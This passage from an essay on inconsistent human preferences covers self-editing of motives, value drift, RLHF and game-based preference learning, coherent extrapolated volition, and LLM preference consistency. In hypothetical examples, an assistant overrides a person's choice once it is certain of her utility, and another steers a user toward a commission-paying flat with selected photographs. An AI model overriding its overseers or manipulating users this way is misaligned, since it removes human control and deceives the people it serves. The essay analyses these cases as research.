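Today she wishes she cared less about work. If the clinic goes by this second-order preference, it should weaken her ambition. If it goes by what she would approve of afterwards, it should weaken her attachment to her children, because she would then enjoy her success without missing them. A bargain between the two motives might rule out any edit that left her worse off than she is now in either respect, and only the third edit meets that condition.

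Later approval is the least reliable of the three, because the edit helps produce it. The clinic could raise every score in the last column to 10 by also making her pleased with whatever it had done. Her later disapproval would be more informative. If she would regret an edit even after it had changed her motives, she has a strong reason to refuse it.

Her second-order preference has the advantage that the clinic hasn't altered it. But she may have picked it up from relatives who disapprove of working mothers, or hold it only when she is tired. It deserves more weight if she still holds it on good days and after hearing what each of the three lives would be like.

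The bargain protects both things the lawyer cares about, but its result depends on her starting point. If her success at work had been 1 instead of 4, weakening her ambition would have passed too. A bargain could also let a heroin addict's craving block treatment, which is absurd if the addict wants to be rid of the craving. So it makes sense to start with what a person wants to want, and to use the other two standards as checks. The lawyer would then learn that weakening her ambition would harm her career, and would have to decide whether to accept that.

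Doctors have faced a similar problem with brain implants. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* describes a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose implant caused mania that medication could not control. With the device on, he did not count as competent to give informed consent. One answer is to let him decide with the device off, provided he is competent then. Kraemer, who wrote about the case, suggests the man may have felt more like himself with it on, but this is speculative because it does not rest on his own account. Competence can sometimes settle which state of a person should decide, but it doesn't help with the lawyer, who would be competent before and after any of the edits.

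### Approval at every step

A person who can edit herself once can do it again, and each new version may approve of the next. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines a series of this kind as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this as a proposal that an extremely advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves perfectly. In the story, seven versions of Armstrong follow one another:

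1. The original wants to care more about other people.
2. The second cares about all humans impartially, and decides to care more about animals.
3. The third sees no reason to value humans above animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. The fourth finds the boundary of sentience unclear, and extends its concern to all living things.
5. The fifth finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of things like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
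6. The sixth reasons that anything may be beautiful to someone, and values everything.
7. The seventh is upset that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. It decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

The original would refuse to become the seventh version, even though each version chose the next. Armstrong claims only that this could happen, and wants the initial values to win if they conflict greatly with the later ones. The seventh version's values don't gain authority from having grown out of the original's, since, as Armstrong points out, torture could probably make a person accept any values.

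The self-torturer also went wrong through a series of small steps, but at setting 1,000 she could see her mistake. The seventh Armstrong can't see his, because the edits have changed the standard for judging the result. Suppose each version accepts a successor that keeps 90% of its values. After six edits, only about 53% of the original values remain. If the original instead insists that every later version keep at least 80% of its own values, the series stops after two edits, at 81%.

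The essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* recommends fixing a limit in advance for this reason. It compares playing a computer game for just ten more minutes, again and again, to a story in which Gandhi takes pills that gradually make him willing to murder. Someone who decides early in the evening to stop at midnight has a better chance of getting to bed.

A fixed limit can also prevent improvement. In replies to Armstrong, one reader points out that a committed racist would never approve a version of himself that had overcome his prejudice. Another compares the original Armstrong to a child who refuses to grow up because adults care less about play. Other readers blame the reasoning in the story. They argue that an unclear boundary between sentient and non-sentient things doesn't make all living things equally sentient, and that a smarter fourth version should have noticed the mistake.

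One proposed remedy is for each new version to argue its case to the original, who must agree before the series continues. This would let the racist change his mind when he hears good reasons. But a much cleverer version might manipulate the original into agreeing, and someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation. Even so, the remedy separates edits the original can see a reason for beforehand from edits that look good only to someone who has already made them. The first kind may correct an error, but the original has no reason to trust the second.

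### Objections and replies

Conflicting motives can protect a person from mistakes. If the lawyer lost her attachment to her children, she might not notice when they became unhappy. Bostrom suggests that people are often content to let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Someone who wrote down a tidy set of goals and then protected them, as Omohundro expects, could no longer discover that she had made a mistake.

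Bostrom and Sandberg can reply that their test is partly meant to catch such problems, since anyone applying it has to work out what a motive does before removing it. They may find that the motive no longer does anything useful, or that a person can get the same protection in another way. The reply is stronger for changes that people can try out and undo, such as an implant that doctors can turn down, than for changes a person cannot reverse, such as a gene her parents had altered before she was born.

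Others object that inner conflict is part of a human life. A commenter on Armstrong's story argues that developing one's own values is essential to being a person, so nobody can leave the whole task to someone else. A person without conflicts might also have less to strive for, and Häggström thought a good future needed things to strive for. But people already change their motives on purpose. Bostrom notes that someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom and Sandberg list jealousy, heartbreak, envy and despair among the feelings that may have served reproduction at the expense of happiness. A person with half as much jealousy would still be recognisably human, though this is harder to say of someone who was never torn about anything.

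The most serious objection is that redesigning motivation could let some people control others. *Surrendering to big brother might be the least bad option*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, mentions drugs and targeted brain surgery as ways to eliminate crime by removing the urge to commit it. Employers would have their own reasons to offer edits. The lawyer's firm might pay to weaken her attachment to her children, and a year later she would thank the firm for it. An emulation would be even more vulnerable, because whoever controlled its computer could edit it without asking.

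Advocates can answer that other people already exploit human motives. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of alcohol, heroin and crack cocaine, which take over the brain's reward system, and mention vaccines as a possible defence. An edit that removed a person's weakness for such drugs could leave them freer. That is a good reason to let people choose some edits for themselves, but it does not justify letting an employer or a government choose for them. A person whose job depends on accepting an edit is hardly choosing freely.

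### Conflicts that redesign cannot remove

Engineers may one day make people's valuations less noisy and their cravings weaker. They could also help a person whose motives conflict, but only by changing what she cares about. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry an extremely charitable person, but dislikes being around such people because they often put strangers before their families. She could edit away the dislike, but then she would no longer mind if the person she loved neglected her. She might reasonably decide that this would change her too much, and keep the conflict.

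No redesign could reconcile values that contradict each other, either. Suppose a woman accepts all five of Arrhenius's premises about populations. An emulation of her brain that ran a million times faster and without noise might find the contradiction among them sooner, but the contradiction would remain. An engineer could remove her attachment to one of the premises, and she might not miss it afterwards, but she would first have to tell the engineer which one to remove.

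## What AI can aim at when human preferences conflict

Developers of AI systems cannot edit their users' motives, but they still have to decide what a system should do when those motives conflict. Researchers use the term "alignment target" for whatever a system is meant to be faithful to, such as people's instructions, preferences or values. In practice, the target is often preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

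### One score for each answer

A common way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts these picks. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula linking scores to picks is

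P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

so an answer that scores 0.85 more than another should win 70% of the time.

Suppose raters compare three answers and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. To match the first two results, A must score 0.85 more than B, and B must score 0.85 more than C. With those scores, A should beat C about 84% of the time, but it wins only 30%. The best compromise is to give all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

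Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the scores that best fit raters' comparisons rank answers by how often each one beats an answer drawn at random from the sample. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each answer then wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, an average of 50%, so all three get the same score. Training moves the language model towards answers with higher scores, so equal scores leave the relative frequencies of the three answers unchanged. If the model gave A six times as often as C before training, it will still do so afterwards, although 70% of raters prefer C.

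The scores also depend on which answers the developers happened to sample. Suppose half of the sampled answers are versions of A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C. If two versions of the same answer count as a tie, the average win rates are:

A: 0.5 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 50%

B: 0.5 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 45%

C: 0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.25 × 50% = 55%

C now comes first only because the sample contains more copies of the answer it beats. This could easily happen, since language models often produce many near-copies of one answer.

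Raters with different but consistent rankings could produce a cycle with majorities of two-thirds. A cycle with majorities of 70% exceeds the limit of 1 that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1. So if the same people made all three comparisons, some of their choices did not come from transitive rankings.

Cycles between whole AI systems are weaker evidence of inconsistency. The following case adapts an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Each system is equally likely to give any of three answers, and the numbers show how good the answers are:

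| | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| System 1 | 2, 4 or 9 |
| System 2 | 1, 6 or 8 |
| System 3 | 3, 5 or 7 |

A rater who always picks the better answer will prefer system 1's answer to system 2's, system 2's to system 3's, and system 3's to system 1's, each in five of the nine possible pairings. Her preferences between answers are consistent, and one score per answer describes them exactly.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data. Such cycles are probably uncommon when one answer is clearly better than another, and the scores work well in those cases.

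### Treating the choice as a game

Some researchers have dropped the scores and work directly with the win rates. They imagine two players who each name an answer, or a set of probabilities for choosing one. A player's win rate is the chance that a rater prefers that player's answer. The language model should then use the probabilities with the best worst-case win rate. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes this as

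π* = arg max over π of the min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π is the model's way of answering and π′ is any rival's.

In the 70% cycle, a model that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time. If it gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its win rates are:

Against A: 50% + 20% × (c − b)

Against B: 50% + 20% × (a − c)

Against C: 50% + 20% × (b − a)

The model avoids falling below 50% against any of them only if c is at least b, a is at least c, and b is at least a. All three must then be equal, so the model should give each answer a third of the time. This result depends only on the win rates, not on how many copies of each answer the developers sampled.

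However, this method does not settle which answer is best. It gives each answer a one-third chance whether the majorities are 51% or 90%, so someone who asks the same question three times may get three different answers. That may be fine when the request is for a poem, but if the ornament shopper asked such a system to buy a box for her, it would in effect pick one at random, which she could do without its help.

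Mixing answers makes more sense when the cycle comes from disagreement within a group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a system with one fixed answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus. But the game requires a mixture only when no answer wins a majority against each of the others. If 51% of people prefer A to each alternative, the system always answers A, and the other 49% never get an answer they prefer.

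### Ratings with no preference behind them

Both methods assume that a rater's pick expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this by comparing the scores people gave when they rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

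One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

In 44 cases from PRISM, a person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the person had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement about which exchanges anyone could have an opinion on. Still, it is hard to see what stable value could explain the three scores for the greeting.

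Random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample, but these errors seem to lean in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. For example, if three of five raters call a request harmless and two of those three are dropped, a 3–2 majority for "harmless" becomes a 2–1 majority for "harmful".

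This doesn't show that the filtered judgements are better. The link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Dropping inconsistent raters could also remove some people who are sincerely more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Still, their result shows that the choice of whom to drop is not just a technical detail.

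These raters gave unstable answers, which is different from having cyclic preferences. Developers could learn more by repeating some questions and letting people say they have no opinion.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose developers gave up on ratings and had a system learn what people want by watching what they do. It sees a man go to a casino every Friday and lose money. There are at least four possible explanations:

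- He wants to win money but misjudges the odds.
- He wants exactly what he gets, including the losses, and pursues it perfectly.
- He wants exactly the opposite, and always does whatever is worst by his own standards.
- He wants nothing and simply follows a routine.

The details of all four can be chosen so that they predict the same action in every possible situation, so watching him for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not solve the problem either.

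They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. An explanation has two parts, what the man wants and how he turns his wants into actions. Together, they have to reproduce his behaviour. Let K be the length of the shortest program that does this. No explanation can be much shorter than K, but the three absurd ones come very close:

- **He wants what he gets.** Reward him for doing whatever the program says he does, and add a short instruction to maximise reward.
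- **He wants the opposite.** Put a minus sign in front of that reward and tell him to minimise it.
- **He wants nothing.** Leave the reward at zero and use the program itself as his way of choosing.

Each takes only a few more lines than the program. The sensible explanation has to describe his wish for money and his particular mistakes separately. His behaviour does not reveal how to tell the two apart, so the explanation has to add that information, which may make it longer. A system that preferred simple explanations would have no reason to choose the sensible one and might reject it.

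This is a mathematical version of Goetz's puzzle about the moth that circles a lamp. It matters here because people are inconsistent. If the system could assume that the man was perfectly rational, it could infer a good deal about his wants from his choices. But if it has to allow for mistakes, it also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake.

People understand each other despite this because they make assumptions that go beyond behaviour. They may assume, for instance, that the gambler means it when he says on Saturday that he wishes he had stayed at home. Speech is behaviour too, so the system can learn from it only if someone has specified that sincere regret is a sign of error. The theorem shows that developers have to supply such assumptions, not that the assumptions are unreasonable or hard to write down.

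### What people would want on reflection

A system might instead aim at what people would want if they made fewer mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so someone who hands him box A follows his instruction without giving him what he wants. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that Armstrong's story was meant to challenge, extends this idea to humanity. The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together.

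The proposal allows for inconsistency. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't, and "spread" for a prediction with several possible results. Both weaken a wish's influence, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

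If the system predicts that, after reflection, the ornament shopper would be equally likely to settle on any of the three boxes, it should not choose one for her. But it could stop someone from smashing the ornaments if she would want them intact whichever box she chose.

The strongest objection is that reflection may leave too little agreement for the system to do much. Different starting points usually led to different results in Freivogel's simulations, and years of thought have not settled the dispute over Arrhenius's premises. The result may also depend on the method of prediction. In Armstrong's story, a system that followed every approved change would end up destroying all life, while one that gave the original Armstrong a veto would not. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes to determine how the system extrapolates them, but the system would already need some method to work out those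 wishes.

Yudkowsky can reply that the system should stop safely when there is no agreement, and that people may agree about disasters even if they disagree about everything else. On that view, coherent extrapolated volition would work better as a safeguard than as a plan for the future.

### Several values at once

The system could also represent a person's values separately, without forcing them into one ranking. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a 2018 paper in which Eckersley used impossibility results to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) works out what this means for an AI assistant that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let a human decide.

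Start with a person who has a single utility function but chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the assistant is certain that a plan is worth 10 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0, it gets 10 by acting and only 9 on average by letting her decide. So it overrides her. Now suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and only she knows which. Acting is worth 0 on average, while letting her decide is worth

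0.5 × (0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0.1 × −10) = 4

so the assistant asks her. It has a reason to accept human control as long as it is uncertain and her judgement is good enough.

Next, suppose she makes no mistakes but has two values:

| | Income | Time with family |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | 10 | 2 |
| Job Y | 4 | 9 |

If forced to choose, she will pick X when she gives income more than about 54% of the weight, and Y when she gives it less. She has no fixed weight, so she picks X on some days and Y on others. An assistant that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her changes of mind as errors. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop letting her decide. Benavoli and colleagues show that this problem disappears if she can say that she can't rank the jobs and the assistant keeps track of both values. Letting her decide is then never clearly worse than the alternatives,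 as long as she makes no mistakes.

The weakness of this approach is that it often gives no answer. The assistant can recommend an option only if it is better on every count, so it cannot choose between the jobs, just as the woman could not put a price on sunlight. That is reasonable if it can let her decide, but a self-driving car that must swerve left or right has no time to ask. Adding more values makes it less likely that any option will be better on every count.

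### Norms and reasons in place of preferences

A solicitor can serve a client who keeps changing his mind about his will. She explains the consequences of each version, checks that nobody is pressuring him, and refuses to forge a signature. She doesn't need his complete ranking of possible wills, because she can follow her profession's norms for treating undecided clients. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should likewise follow norms that suit their roles and that the people affected by the systems have agreed on.

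In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend this idea to institutions as well as AI systems. They object that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. A man who puts his career before his relationships has the same ranking whether he is ambitious or gives in to social pressure. A ranking also cannot show that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They recommend "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, and distinguish values from addictions and passing fads.

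One method, from Klingefjord and colleagues, uses interviews. Participants consider how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. If researchers asked which choice the chatbot should recommend, people would split into two camps, and if they asked for general principles, the answers might be slogans. Instead, they ask what the chatbot should pay attention to when it chooses its words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on this.

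Reasons could also help resolve conflicts within one person. Someone torn between honesty and tact might realise that she cares about both out of respect for other people, and that respect requires honesty in some situations and tact in others. She could then resolve the conflict without arbitrarily reversing a preference. But such a broader value may not always exist.

The main objection is that someone has to decide which norms and reasons count. Edelman and colleagues say they restrict only the form of values, not their content, but one of their examples would exclude "acquiring wealth" as only a means to something else, and some people may want wealth for its own sake. Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was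 the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views.

There is little practical evidence so far, and Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical". The approach is most promising where norms already exist, as for solicitors and doctors.

### Helping people become more consistent

AI systems could also help people resolve their conflicts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems change what people want whether or not developers intend it, so developers should control how this happens. They propose that a system should try to improve a person's life within five constraints:

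- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should not regret the result when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone without the system, or with a suitable alternative such as a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
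- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Suppose an assistant notices that a woman's preferences among three flats form a cycle. It could show her the cycle, ask which comparison she trusts least, and work out what each flat would cost if she put a price on sunlight. Or it could show her flat C in bright sunshine every morning until she preferred it. Either method would make her preferences consistent, and she might be equally pleased with the result, but the second is manipulation.

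The five constraints do not reliably separate the two methods. Both remove the conflict, and both could pass the test of reflective endorsement, just as the lawyer could come to approve of any edit. The photographs could all be accurate, so they need not give her any false beliefs. Bounded influence would rule them out only if they changed her preferences too much, and it might also rule out honest advice that changed her mind completely. Its formula also compares average preferences. A system that was equally likely to push a lawyer strongly towards her work or strongly towards her children would therefore pass, because the average would not change.

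A better test is how the change happens. Help gives a person reasons she can examine and reject, and it still works if she knows what the system is doing. The woman loses nothing by learning that the assistant is trying to show her a cycle in her preferences. But if she learned that it had chosen the photographs to make her want flat C, she would have good reason to distrust her new preference. It also matters whether the assistant favors a particular result. If it always steers people to the flat that pays the highest commission, it is not helping them find out what they want.

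This test also has limits. A very persuasive system could find a good argument for each of the three flats and choose which one to present. Some useful methods, such as hiding the biscuits from someone who has asked for help with a diet, work without giving reasons. In that case, her request, made before the change, justifies the method in place of reasons.

The starting point is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would be without the system makes little sense for an addict, whose preferences may need to change a lot. They discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Under that rule, the system would often have to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran conclude that their framework cannot determine which changes are improvements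 without further value judgements.

### Whether AI systems are consistent

An assistant that contradicts itself would be a poor guide to consistency. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They reported that a utility function fitted the choices well and that larger models were more consistent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put this to a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that chooses saving ten hectares of forest over building a museum, for example, should also choose saving twenty hectares over building it. They had the model choose between every version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checked whether it chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

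When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But on average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of reversals. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80%. So a model's preferences might form a cycle, in which it prefers twenty hectares to ten, ten hectares to the museum, and the museum to twenty hectares.

The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of the time. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, since a utility function can describe a model's choices well overall even if the model makes many small reversals.

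The studies' findings differ more clearly on the effect of model size. Among three versions of GPT-5.4, the mid-sized one was the most consistent, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the scores of all three, raising the smallest model's from 25% to 58%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%. Developers have since released more capable models, which may do better.

The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about protecting lives and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the human writing they learned from. If so, replacing inconsistent human raters with an AI system could bring back some of the same conflicts.

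Developers should not always want a system to be consistent, either. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should outrank any amount of success at a task. A system built this way violates continuity, because no gain at the task could make up for even a tiny chance of disobeying. They think this can work for shutdown because the instruction is clear. But if a robot gave "do not kill" the same priority and applied it literally, it could never drive to fetch a coffee, because every drive carries a small risk of a fatal accident.

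### Which targets need consistent people

The targets differ in how much consistency they require and in what happens when it is missing:

| Target | What has to be consistent | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | The raters' combined preferences | The scores hide the conflict |
| Game between answers | Nothing | The system may choose at random |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want after reflection, on the matters where the system acts | The system waits or stops |
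| Several utility functions | Each value taken separately | The system cannot choose, or asks |
| Norms and reasons | Enough shared norms for the system's role | People have to negotiate |
| Helping people become consistent | The standard for what counts as an improvement | Help can turn into manipulation |

Only the first needs people's present preferences to fit a single ranking. An assistant that books trains or drafts letters can manage with clear instructions, sensible norms and an occasional question to its user, even if that user could never rank a career against having children.

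The conflict is harder to avoid when a system has to make a large, irreversible decision. Suppose a government asked an AI system to plan the size of the population over the next thousand years. The system could represent several views about population ethics, follow agreed norms, or return the question to the government. But the population will still grow or shrink while people postpone the decision, and the result will fit some of Arrhenius's premises better than others.
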